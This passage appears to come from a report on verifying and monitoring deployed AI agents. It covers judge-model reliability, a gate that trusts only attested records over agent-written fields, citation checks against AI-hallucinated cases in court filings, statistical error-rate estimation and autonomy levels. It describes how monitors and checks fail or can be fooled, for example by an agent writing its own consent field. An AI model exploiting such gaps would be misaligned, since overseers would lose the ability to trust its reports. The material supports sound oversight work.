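| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 24% | 46% |

The over-claiming columns show the share of requirements needing judgement that a model classed as checkable. The under-claiming column shows the share of checkable requirements that it would have sent to a judge. A firm that chose GPT-4o because it over-claimed little on regulations would have chosen the model that over-claimed the most of the four for the credit agent. Rhodes's explanation is that agent rules sound mechanical because they mention fields such as `customer_consent_logged`, which look like something a program can read.

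The last column is rough because it depends on only 24 requirements. The rule set marks 20 of them as needing both a fixed check and a judge. If those 20 count as checkable, four remain. GPT-4o got three of the four wrong, and Opus got one wrong.

More detailed instructions made the models agree more often, but often on the wrong answer. Rhodes gave the models a decision procedure with eight worked examples, and the share of AI Act requirements on which they disagreed fell from 65% to 34%. Across all the regulatory text, the models went from disagreement to unanimity on 71 requirements, and they were right about 57.7% of them. Answering "checkable" every time would have been right for 74.6%. Nearly all the models' errors were calling checkable requirements uncheckable, which would mostly waste money rather than hide violations. With eight different but equally correct examples, the models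 came to agree on a somewhat different set of requirements and were right about 75.9% of them.

Another option is to trust a "checkable" label only when all four models agree on it. On regulatory text, 97% of the requirements that all four labeled checkable were in fact checkable, but these made up only about a fifth of all the checkable requirements. On the credit agent's rules, only 83% of the unanimous labels were correct, because the models made the same kind of mistake, as judge models often do.

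### Why agreement with a judge proves little

Rhodes then tested the checks instead of the labels. For each AI Act requirement, a program's verdicts had to match those of a reference judge model. Programs that matched the judge well on one set of cases also did so on new ones, so the agreement was not just chance. But the test didn't identify which requirements a program could check.

At the strictest setting, 43 requirements passed and 79% of them were checkable. That share is high partly because the judge gave the same verdict on every case for 16 of the 43, so a program could match it by always returning that verdict. Among the other 27, 67% were checkable, compared with 62% of all the requirements on which the judge's verdict varied, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

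Suppose a disclosure has to be "adequate", and the judge model in practice accepts anything longer than 200 words. A program that counts words will agree with the judge every time because it applies the same length rule, but their agreement doesn't show whether the disclosure is adequate.

### A gate based on attested records

Rhodes's alternative is a gate called COVER. A model writes a check that takes named facts from the record of what the agent did and applies a fixed rule to them. The check then has to pass four tests, none of which asks a model for its opinion:

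1. It must do more than hand the question back. One check for the credit agent was `not agent_gave_restructuring_advice`, which leaves the whole judgement to the model that fills in that value.
2. It must read *attested records*, meaning data produced by infrastructure that the agent can't write to.
3. Changing one of the facts must be able to change the verdict.
4. Rewording the record without changing its meaning must leave the verdict the same.

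If a check fails any test or crashes, a judge model checks the requirement instead. A broken check therefore adds a model call but doesn't let a violation through.

The consent field fails the second test because the agent writes it. The agent must not set `customer_consent_logged` to true without explicit consent, but a check that read the field would show only what the agent recorded, not whether the customer consented. Reconciling a ledger with a report that the agent generated from it has the same problem. In the clinic, the pharmacy's record is attested. The patient's chart is attested only while the agent can't edit it, which would change if the clinic let the same agent draft chart notes.

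Rhodes ran the gate on the credit agent's 73 requirements, 49 of which were checkable:

| Method | Requirements sent to a fixed check | Of these, wrongly | Precision | Share of checkable requirements found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four models agree | 41 | 7 | 82.9% | 69% |
| COVER's gate | 20 | 3 | 85.0% | 35% |

The gate rejected five of the seven mistakes that the models had made unanimously, but it also found only half as many checkable requirements as the unanimity rule. Rhodes chose the gate's settings on half of the requirements and tested them on the other half. In that test, *precision*, the share of requirements sent to a fixed check that were in fact checkable, was 90.0% for the gate and 89.5% for unanimity. On this evidence, the gate makes fewer mistakes mainly because it accepts fewer requirements, and Rhodes acknowledges that it missed its target.

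The gate also can't detect when a check covers only part of a requirement. One of the credit agent's obligations had three clauses, but its check tested only one.

The study is small and has a single author, who works at an AI company. The gate ran on 36 invented records, and GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 are far behind current models. Rhodes also tested a newer but small reasoning model, which over-claimed on 92% of the credit agent's judgement requirements. A language model assigned the "correct" labels for the regulatory text. When a person labelled 53 FINRA rules instead, the models agreed about as poorly as before, but all four mostly under-claimed. The opposite errors may therefore depend on how finely one divides the rules.

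The finding that one model's sorting is unreliable seems fairly secure for models of that generation, but the case for the gate as a whole is weaker. Requiring attested records makes sense regardless of these percentages, because an agent's account of itself is not independent, however accurate everything else is. An organisation with a manageable number of requirements should probably have people sort them once, in advance.

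### Splitting a legal citation

People can also make a task more checkable by dividing it. "Is this legal brief correct?" needs a lawyer, but much of the question breaks down into smaller ones. Suppose a brief claims that courts may excuse a missed deadline when a lawyer was ill, and supports this with a quotation from an earlier case:

| Question | Check | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
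| Does the case exist? | Lookup | The quotation may be invented |
| Does the quotation appear in it? | Text match | The judge may have been describing an argument she rejected |
| Does the passage support the claim? | Judge model or human reader | The point may not help the client |
| Is the argument sound? | Lawyer who knows the case | The court may still disagree |

The first two checks need no interpretation. They also make the third easier, because the judge model receives one claim and one passage instead of a whole brief. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a free lookup service that compares citations with more than 18 million in its database. She also asks whether a later court has overturned the decision, a question that falls between the third and fourth checks. Lawyers answer it with a *citator*, a register of how later decisions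 have treated earlier ones.

An output can pass a check and still contain errors that the check doesn't cover. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed invented quotation marks from a brief but left the false legal claims in place. A text match would then have no quotations to compare, so the brief would pass that check despite the false claims.

A model can propose the division. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, recommends asking for an answer together with a way of verifying it, such as a checklist for an independent model to go through. For an insurer's decision, one item might be consistency with close precedents. This takes little effort to start with, but a model that has overlooked a problem in its answer may well leave it off the checklist too.

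### What happens without the first check

Many filings evidently reach court without anyone even looking up their sources. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists court decisions where a judge found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. The list had 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Vaquill AI reports that it had 2,184 by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks notes that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

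Other counts use different criteria. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports 284 Canadian decisions on faulty AI use by 4 November, 230 of them involving cases that don't exist. For England and Wales, Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) cites at least 25 cases this year, a count that also includes undisclosed AI use and other problems. These figures can't be converted into error rates because nobody knows how many filings used AI. They also omit invented citations that no court noticed or mentioned.

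The company LawDistrict sorted 3,609 documented errors by type, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings*. Invented cases made up 53%, false quotations 20% and misdescribed real cases 26%. Looking up each case and matching each quotation against its source could have caught the first two types, which are nearly three quarters of the total. The share is probably lower among all errors in AI-assisted filings, because an opponent can quickly prove that a case doesn't exist but has to read a real one to find that it was misdescribed.

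Skipping a quick check can have serious consequences. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark dispute in New York in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief didn't exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, though a program could have looked up all 60 in seconds. After further false citations in later filings, the judge entered a default judgment against his client, and the lawyer had to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

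The lookup also has to use a record known to be authentic. In 2023, two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* submitted at least six court decisions that did not exist. Charlotin records that when the court questioned them, they produced copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

The check is still necessary when the model has access to real case law. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering.

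### Splitting a damage report

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) presents HAIMEDA, a system that divides its checks in a similar way. It is "neuro-symbolic" because it combines fixed logical rules with neural networks. HAIMEDA helps a publicly appointed expert witness in Germany write reports on damaged medical devices for insurers, courts and public authorities. He is bound by confidentiality and cannot send case files to an outside provider, so a small language model on a local computer drafts the text.

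Before the model writes anything, fixed rules check whether it has enough information. To describe the damage, for instance, it needs the device's category and either the device's type and serial number, or the party involved and a description of the damage. Without one of these combinations, a model would probably invent the missing details.

After the model has written a section, a program compares it with the source in both directions, looking for content that the source doesn't support and for content that the draft has left out. It matches dates, identifiers and numbers by pattern, so "2024-11-03" and "03.11.2024" count as the same date. For whole statements, it combines several measures of similarity, some based on shared words and others on a neural network's representation of the meaning. Sigloch and Benzmüller tested each part 100 times with deliberate errors:

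| What the system checked | Invented content caught | Missing content caught |
|---|---|---|
| Required information, before writing | Not applicable | 100% |
| Dates, identifiers and numbers | 83% | 90% |
| Key phrases | 76% | 90% |
| Whole statements | 72% | 65% |

The program can compare two dates exactly, but it first has to find them in running text, which is probably why it missed 17% of the invented values. The check on required information took less than 20 milliseconds, while checking the statements in a chapter took 16.6 seconds on average. The paper gives no false alarm rates, so the detection rates are hard to judge, because a system can catch more errors by flagging more text, whether or not it is wrong.

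In the practical trial, one expert, who had also helped develop the system, wrote three reports with it and three without. Writing time fell by half and document research by a third, but final review took twice as long. Overall he saved 30% of his time, not counting work that the system didn't affect, such as inspecting the devices. Six reports by one person can't establish how much time others would save, and the trial didn't measure whether the finished reports contained more or fewer errors. The doubled review time fits the evidence from GDPval that checking takes up much of the time saved by faster drafting.

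### Omissions

One objection to splitting is that it rewards whatever is easy to check. A brief could pass every citation test and still leave out the client's best argument. Hicks cites research in which even the strongest models sometimes dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or conceded points unnecessarily. HAIMEDA's lowest detection rate was also for missing statements. A team that tracks the share of items passed will be tempted to add easy items, which will raise its score even if the work doesn't improve.

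The best way to catch omissions is to write requirements that start from the source as well as from the output. A program can list every earlier drug in the pharmacy's record and check that the clinic's letter mentions each one. A judge model can list the arguments in a client's earlier filings and look for each one in the new brief. Each possible omission then becomes a specific question. HAIMEDA's 90% for missing dates, identifiers and numbers suggests this works well for structured facts.

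Checking for omissions against a list works less well when most of the source is irrelevant. A chart may contain hundreds of facts, and a good letter leaves most of them out, so someone has to judge which omissions matter. The check would catch a missing mention of the father's tuberculosis only if someone had thought to list household illnesses. The clinic can reduce the temptation to count easy items by recording "not assessed" for every requirement that no check covers, so that nine passes on codes and dates don't look like approval of the letter. The clinic still needs a rheumatologist to look for what is missing.

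## Estimating the error rate of a running system

Once the clinic's agent is writing 1,000 letters a week, the clinic needs to know what share of them are bad and whether that share is rising. A rheumatologist can't read them all, and the judge model can but makes mistakes. The clinic can estimate the share by combining expert labels on a few letters with the judge's verdicts on many.

### What a clean record supports

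The simplest estimate uses the expert alone. She reads *n* letters chosen at random and finds nothing wrong. If the true share of bad letters is *b*, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − *b*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *b* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *b*)^*n* = 0.05, so *b* ≈ 3 / *n*

If a reviewer checks 300 letters and finds no bad ones, she can claim that fewer than 1% of letters are bad. To claim a rate below 0.1%, she would have to check 3,000 and find no bad ones, which takes 500 hours at ten minutes a letter. If she finds one bad letter among the *n* she checks, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 4.7 / *n*, and she needs more than 4,700 reviews to claim a rate below 0.1%.

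The bound assumes that every letter had the same chance of selection, that the error rate was steady over the period and that the letters are independent. Thirty letters based on one misread chart are closer to one observation than to thirty. The bound also assumes that the expert recognises every bad letter. If she misses 30% of them, it rises to 4.3 / *n*, or about 0.14% after 3,000 clean reviews.

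The clinic also has to fix the number of reviews in advance. If it can stop whenever the record looks good, it will tend to stop when chance has made the error rate look low. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) notes that ordinary confidence intervals generally lose their guarantee when the data determine when to stop. The clinic could instead use *confidence sequences*, which stay valid however often it checks the results.

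### Correcting the judge's count

The judge reads every letter, so chance in the choice of letters matters much less. But its raw count mixes caught errors with false alarms. With *r* for the share of letters it flags, *f* for its false pass rate and *a* for its false alarm rate:

*r* = *b* × (1 − *f*) + (1 − *b*) × *a*

Solving for *b* gives:

*b* = (*r* − *a*) / (1 − *f* − *a*)

Suppose the judge flags 8% of letters, catches 80% of bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. The true error rate is then (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 4%. Out of 1,000 letters, 40 are bad. The judge flags 32 of those and 48 of the 960 good ones, for a total of 80, which is twice the number of bad letters.

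Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judge models and add an interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. If the judge has read *N* letters, and experts have labelled *B* bad and *G* good letters to measure those rates, then, leaving out small-sample adjustments:

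variance = [*r*(1 − *r*)/*N* + *b*² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*B* + (1 − *b*)² × *a*(1 − *a*)/*G*] / (1 − *f* − *a*)²

The 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the variance on each side of the estimate. For 10,000 letters and an estimate of 4%:

| How the clinic knows the judge's error rates | 95% interval for the share of bad letters |
|---|---|
| It knows them exactly | 3.3% to 4.7% |
| From 100 bad and 1,000 good letters | 2.1% to 5.9% |
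| From 100 bad and 100 good letters | 0% to 9.5% |

Nearly all the extra width comes from the false alarm rate, because a small error in that rate affects all the good letters, which are 96% of the total. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample, then dividing the remaining labels between bad and good letters according to the judge's mistakes. With 200 labels, their rule assigns about 30 to bad letters and 170 to good ones, which narrows the last interval to 0–8.3%.

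Even so, the clinic would estimate the error rate better without the judge. If the expert labelled 200 random letters and found 4% bad, the interval would be roughly 1.3% to 6.7%. A random sample of that size would contain only about eight bad letters, so finding 30 would take around 750 reviews. Planted errors could make up the shortfall, but only if the judge misses them as often as it misses real ones.

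Lee and colleagues worked out when correcting a judge's estimate of the error rate works better than estimating the rate directly from the same labels. If 4% of letters are bad, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad letters must be correct about 97% of the time for the correction to work better. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users compare two chatbots' answers, met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

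The correction can also give impossible results. If the clinic's judge flagged only 3% of letters, the formula would return −2.7%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to find similar pairs among 65,704 pairs from reviews of scientific papers, and set the estimate to zero when the corrected result was negative. The classifier's false alarm rate was estimated from three mistakes on 94 pairs. The true false alarm rate could plausibly be from 0.7% to 9%, so a low count of flagged pairs would be weak evidence of how many were actually similar.

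### Prediction-powered inference

A different method never estimates the judge's two error rates. *Prediction-powered inference*, which *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced under that name, starts from the judge's average and corrects it by the average difference between expert and judge on a random subset. Count a verdict as 1 if it is "bad" and 0 if it is "good". The judge alone reads *N* letters, and both the judge and the expert read a further *n*:

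estimate = judge's average on the *N* letters + average of (expert − judge) on the *n* letters

variance = variance of the judge's verdicts / *N* + variance of (expert − judge) / *n*

Suppose *N* is 10,000 and the judge flags 8% of those letters. The expert reviews a random 500 and finds 20 bad letters. The judge flagged 16 of those 20 and also 24 good letters, for 40 in all. The average difference is (20 − 40) / 500, or −4%, so the estimated error rate is 8% − 4% = 4%.

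The variance of the difference is 0.0544, so the interval is 4% plus or minus 2.1 percentage points. The expert's 500 labels alone would give a narrower interval, plus or minus 1.7 points, because this judge makes so many mistakes that correcting for them adds more noise than its 10,000 verdicts remove.

A tuned version avoids the problem by giving the judge less weight:

estimate = expert's average on *n* + λ × (judge's average on *N* − judge's average on *n*)

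If the judge flags a smaller share of the sample than of the other letters, the sample probably contains fewer bad letters than usual, so the formula raises the estimate. Setting λ to 1 gives the basic method and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value here is about 0.37. This is how the methods compare, with a better judge alongside:

| Use of 500 random expert labels | Judge misses 20% of bad letters and flags 5% of good ones | Judge misses 10% and flags 1% |
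|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | ±1.7 points | ±1.7 points |
| Correction for the judge's error rates | ±2.8 points | ±1.2 points |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | ±2.1 points | ±1.1 points |
| Tuned version | ±1.5 points | ±1.0 points |

The order of the table's last three rows reflects a general result. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that in large samples basic prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than the error-rate correction, and that for yes-or-no labels the tuned version is as precise as any method can be. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for planning, which is that the number of labels needed falls by a fraction roughly equal to the squared correlation between predictions and labels. For the weaker judge in the table this is 0.29, so the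 clinic needs about 29% fewer labels.

Lee and colleagues point out one advantage of the older error-rate correction. If the share of bad letters rises from 4% to 10% after the expert labelled her 500, and the judge's error rates stay the same, the judge flags 12.5% of letters. The error-rate correction gives (0.125 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 10%, which is right. Basic prediction-powered inference subtracts the old difference of 4 points and gives 8.5%, so the clinic needs fresh labels to use that method.

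### Why a judge can't save many labels on a strong model

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on what any such method can save. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. With a random sample of labels and unlimited judge verdicts, the best unbiased method makes each label worth at most:

1 / (1 − ρ²) labels

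They then showed that ρ² is at most one half if the judge is right no more often than the model it judges. In that case, the judge can at best halve the number of expert labels needed.

The theorem applies to the clinic's weaker judge, which makes 56 mistakes per 1,000 letters (eight missed errors and 48 false alarms), when only 40 of those letters are bad. The expert's labels are needed to measure the judge's error rate, which is higher than the error rate the clinic wants to know. A judge that caught all 40 bad letters and flagged 40 good ones would do much better, but it would still reduce the number of labels needed by only 48%. The theorem doesn't apply to the better judge in the table, which makes about 14 mistakes per 1,000 letters. With that judge, each label is as informative as about three labels without a judge.

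Dorner and colleagues tested 2024 models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on MT-Bench. With yes-or-no verdicts, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Newer judges would be more accurate, but so would the models they judge. The accuracy a judge needs also rises as an agent improves. If 99.5% of the clinic's letters were good, a judge would have to be right more than 99.5% of the time to avoid the limit.

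The theorem assumes that experts label a uniformly random sample, that nobody has outside knowledge of the judge's error rates, and that the judge is no better at judging than the model is at the task. The last assumption often fails where checking is easy. For example, a judge with access to the pharmacy's record may well be more accurate than an agent that wrote the letter without it.

Choosing which letters to label is another way round the limit. In the clinic's case, 40% of the letters that the weaker judge flags are bad, compared with 0.9% of the rest. Instead of labelling 500 letters at random, the expert could read a random 150 of the flagged letters and a random 350 of the others. She would find about 60 bad letters in the first group and three in the second. Weighting each group by its share of all letters gives:

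0.08 × 60/150 + 0.92 × 3/350 ≈ 4%

The interval is now about plus or minus 1.1 points, which would otherwise take about 1,200 purely random labels. Using the judge this way multiplies the effective number of labels by 2.4, whereas under random sampling the same judge could never have doubled it. The interval is rough because it depends heavily on those three missed letters.

Published savings are smaller. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used a small model's results to decide which benchmark questions to label for a larger one. The method needed an average of 22.9% fewer labels than random sampling for the same precision. The clinic's case is unusually favourable because its errors are rare and cluster among the flagged letters. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) also recommends starting this way, using the automatic scores to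 organise a simple human sample and adding further corrections only if their benefit justifies the added effort.

Other work uses more assumptions instead of more labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds limits on the judge's error rates into the estimate. This can avoid the theorem's restriction if the limits are right, but someone has to know what they are for the current agent. Adding more judges is less promising. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites evidence that a large panel can be worth only a few independent votes because judges share errors.

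Some methods can in principle exceed the factor of two, mostly by dropping an assumption that Dorner and colleagues stated. But the 22.9% saving is a factor of only about 1.3, and all of these methods still need experts.

### Escalation by confidence

The clinic can't use an error rate estimated across all letters to decide what to do with any one of them. For individual letters, it could accept the judge's verdict when the judge's confidence is high and escalate the rest. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows how to choose the confidence threshold so that the judge's verdicts come with a guarantee.

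The method needs a calibration set of cases that people have already judged. A program starts with a strict threshold, say 0.999 on a scale from 0 to 1, and counts how often the judge disagrees with people on cases above it. It then calculates an upper bound on the true disagreement rate, using the same binomial reasoning as the 3 / *n* rule. The program repeats this with slightly lower thresholds until the bound is no longer below the target, then keeps the last threshold that passed. The judge's disagreement rate on the cases it decides is then below the target with 90% probability over the choice of calibration set.

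The judge's own probabilities are a poor measure of confidence, so Jung and colleagues prompted it several times, each time with examples of different people's choices, and measured how far the answers agreed. They also started with a cheap model and moved to a more expensive one only when the cheap one wasn't confident. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred:

| Method, with a target of 85% agreement | Share of cases decided | Share of 1,000 trials that met the target |
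|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 decides everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 decides if its stated confidence is at least 85% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4 with a threshold that just met the target on the calibration set | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Jung and colleagues' method, with three models | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The third row shows why the upper bound matters. A threshold that barely meets the target error rate on 500 labelled cases will miss that target on new cases about half the time.

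These models are old, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the model. It requires only that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. Jung and colleagues tested what happens when the sources differ by calibrating on answers from one group of chatbots and judging answers from another. The method still met its target more than 90% of the time, but a clinic's inputs could change in other ways.

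Agreement of 85% is far too low for sending medical letters. A stricter target needs more labels. Even if the judge had made no mistakes on 500 calibration cases, the method could guarantee only about 99.5% agreement.

High agreement can also hide the errors that matter, because a judge that passes every letter still agrees with the expert on all the good ones. The clinic should therefore calibrate on the letters the judge accepts, so that the guarantee limits the share of bad letters among them.

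The clinic also has to keep checking letters that the judge accepts. Its first judge rejected 125 letters, of which 80 were bad, and accepted 875, of which 20 were bad. If the expert reads only the rejected letters, she finds the 80 but never learns of the 20, however long she continues, because reviewing more doubtful cases can't reveal mistakes the judge is confident about. A lender has the same gap, since it doesn't find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

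The clinic can estimate how many accepted letters are bad by auditing some of them at random. If the expert also reads 50 of the accepted letters, each one represents 17.5 accepted letters. Finding one bad letter among the 50 would suggest about 17.5 bad letters among all those accepted, and 97.5 bad letters in total. One week's estimate is very noisy, but combining audits from many weeks reduces the noise. *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (2026) describes methods that use a model's stated confidence to decide which cases people label. The same weighting works for these methods, as long as every letter has some chance of selection and the clinic records that chance.

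### How long a rise goes unnoticed

Suppose 2% of the agent's 1,000 weekly letters are bad, and then a change raises this to 6%. A rheumatologist reads 50 random letters a week, so she goes from finding one bad letter in an average week to finding three. But she would find three or more in about one week in 13 even if nothing had changed. The clinic has to decide how many should trigger an alarm:

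| Alarm if she finds | One false alarm every | Average time to notice the rise | Time for a 95% chance of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more in a week | 13 weeks | 1.7 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 4 or more in a week | 56 weeks | 2.8 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 5 or more in a week | 6 years | 5.6 weeks | 16 weeks |

If the alarm is set at four, the clinic will have sent an average of about 110 extra bad letters by the time it notices the problem, or 280 if noticing takes seven weeks.

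If the clinic learns whether a letter was bad only after 90 days, for instance from the insurer's final decision, the average time to notice rises to almost 16 weeks, and a 95% chance of noticing takes 20 weeks. The average number of extra bad letters rises to about 630. After the repair, the clinic has to wait another 90 days for the first evidence that it worked. Doubling the number of reviews would shorten the 2.8 weeks that noticing takes without the delay, but not the 13-week delay itself.

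A rule-based check that runs on every letter detects a rise in errors much faster. It covers about 200 letters each working day, so if the fault is a wrong total, it finds 12 bad letters a day instead of the usual four. If it raised an alarm at 11 or more in a day, it would give a false alarm about once every 18 months and would catch the rise within two working days 88% of the time. But if the new errors are false statements about earlier treatment, the check's count won't change.

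The judge also reads every letter and can catch some errors that the program misses. With the weaker judge's error rates, flagged letters would rise from 65 to 95 a week. An alarm set at 82 flags a week would detect this in the first week about 93% of the time, and would go off by mistake about once a year. The alarm would therefore usually go off before the expert detected the problem. But flags would rise by the same amount if the agent had not changed and the judge's false alarm rate had gone from 5% to 8%. When the count is high, the clinic can order extra expert reviews, which would show whether the letters or the judge had changed.

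All these figures treat the letters as independent. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, show that this kind of assumption can produce many false alarms. Using 8,537 exchanges between a business-analysis agent and 1,136 users, they randomly split the users into two halves 4,000 times. There was no real difference between the halves, but a test that treated each exchange as independent found at least one difference in 98% of the splits, because a few heavy users could shift a rate. When they grouped exchanges by user and adjusted the thresholds, false alarms fell to 4.5%.

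The adjustment made the test less sensitive. The agent's usual failure rate was 3.6%, and the rate had to rise by 3.2 percentage points for the adjusted test to detect the change 80% of the time, so the test could miss a near doubling of failed answers. The clinic's letters may cluster by doctor or by drug, and if they do, detection would take longer than the table shows.

### When the old error rates no longer apply

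Changing the agent can make the correction misleading. Suppose the clinic upgrades its agent and 4% of letters are still bad. The new agent's mistakes are more coherent, so the judge now catches 40% of them instead of 80%. It flags 6.4% of letters, which the old correction turns into an estimate of 1.9%, and the clinic would wrongly conclude that the upgrade had roughly halved its error rate.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar failure in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions, and Gemma's actual accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers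 from its wrong ones, but was considerably better with Qwen's.

Tuned prediction-powered inference, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead. But it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that still excluded the true difference. In such cases, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of searching for a better formula. He also recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model, with intervals, so that readers can see whether it was reasonable to assume the same rates across models.

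The mix of inputs can change even if the software does not. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 2% of good routine letters and 20% of good complicated ones. If a tenth of letters are complicated, the overall false alarm rate is 3.8%. If the clinic takes on sicker patients and the share of complicated letters rises to 40%, the rate becomes 9.2%. With 4% of letters still bad and the judge still catching 80% of them, a correction that uses the old 3.8% rate would estimate that 10.8% of letters are bad. Keeping separate error rates for routine and complicated letters would prevent this particular mistake.

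Changing the judge is the easiest case, because the clinic can test the new judge on letters that experts have already labelled. This requires only model calls, but the clinic should exclude any letters it used to write the new judge's prompt. Running the same labelled letters through the judge every week would also reveal a change that its provider hadn't announced. If the agent changes, the old letters no longer represent what the system produces, so the clinic needs experts to label new ones.

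The weekly random sample provides reviews of the current agent, but slowly. A clinic that reads 50 letters a week and changes its agent every six weeks never has more than 300 such reviews. Even if all 300 are clean, the clinic can support a claim that fewer than 1% of letters are bad, but not a much stronger one. To support a rate below 0.1%, it would need 60 weeks of clean reviews without changing the agent.

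## How checks limit what a deployed system may do alone

The clinic measures its agent's error rate mainly to decide how much the agent may do without a person. Deployed systems work at roughly four levels of autonomy, and each presupposes something different about the outputs or the people who read them:

| Level | In the clinic | What the clinic needs to know first |
|---|---|---|
| The system drafts | A doctor edits the agent's letter and sends it herself | That she can find and repair its faults faster than she could write the letter |
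| It acts after approval | The agent sends a finished request once a reviewer clicks "approve" | How many bad requests the reviewers let through at their real workload |
| It acts with sampled review | The agent sends every request, and a rheumatologist later reads a random share | The error rate of the current version, and that the clinic can still correct a bad request after it has gone out |
| It acts alone behind automatic gates | Programs and judge models decide which requests go out | How many bad requests pass the gates, counting every requirement and not only those the gates test |

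A person sees every output at both of the first two levels, but a clinic that moves from drafts to approvals may get less checking than it expects. A doctor has to engage with a letter to edit it, while a reviewer can approve one without reading it, and automation bias makes that more likely.

Moving up a level also reduces the evidence the clinic collects. It gets 1,000 expert verdicts a week when reviewers must approve each request, but only 50 when they check a 5% sample. The clinic therefore has to gather most of the evidence for a higher level before it moves up.

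A level applies to an action, not to a whole system. The clinic could let the agent fill in codes that pass an automatic check and still require a doctor's approval for every letter.

### What teams with deployed agents do

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed data on these choices in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. The main results cover the 86 respondents whose systems were in production or on trial with real users.

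Every survey question was optional, so many of the samples are smaller. Of the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their system takes before a person intervenes, 68% said fewer than ten and 47% said fewer than five. Only 31 answered the question on evaluation. Of these, 74% used human review, though the true share could plausibly be from 57% to 86%. Judge models were used by 52% and rule-based checks by 42%, a difference of three respondents. About three quarters of those who used a judge model combined it with human review.

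Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional networks, and they advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The teams also used 2025 models, and developers may allow longer runs now.

Difficulty of checking is only one reason the runs are short. The teams also mentioned response times and agents' unpredictable plans. Errors also build up over a long run. If each step is right 98% of the time, a ten-step run has no errors 82% of the time, and a fifty-step run only 36%.

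One of the 20 teams has an agent, much like the clinic's, that helps clinicians get approval from insurers. The agent always follows the same order: it looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and then identifies risks. A judge model gives each response a confidence score. Experts review the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the high-confidence ones, because the team would otherwise miss mistakes in responses that scored well. The team has to use the experts' verdicts in place of real outcomes, because errors otherwise surface only later, as financial losses or delayed approvals for patients.

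Other teams limit the damage an agent can do. One agent that investigates software incidents can read the live systems but not change them, so its worst output is a misleading bug report. About half of the surveyed systems serve the organisation's own employees, and interviewed teams said errors have less serious consequences there and experts are close by. These restrictions reduce the harm from missed errors, but don't make errors easier to find.

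### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing whether an AI system can be given more autonomy in stages. In October 2025 the state signed an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company whose system has handled prescription renewals for about 190 common drugs since January 2026. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow this. Utah waived its own requirements, and the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

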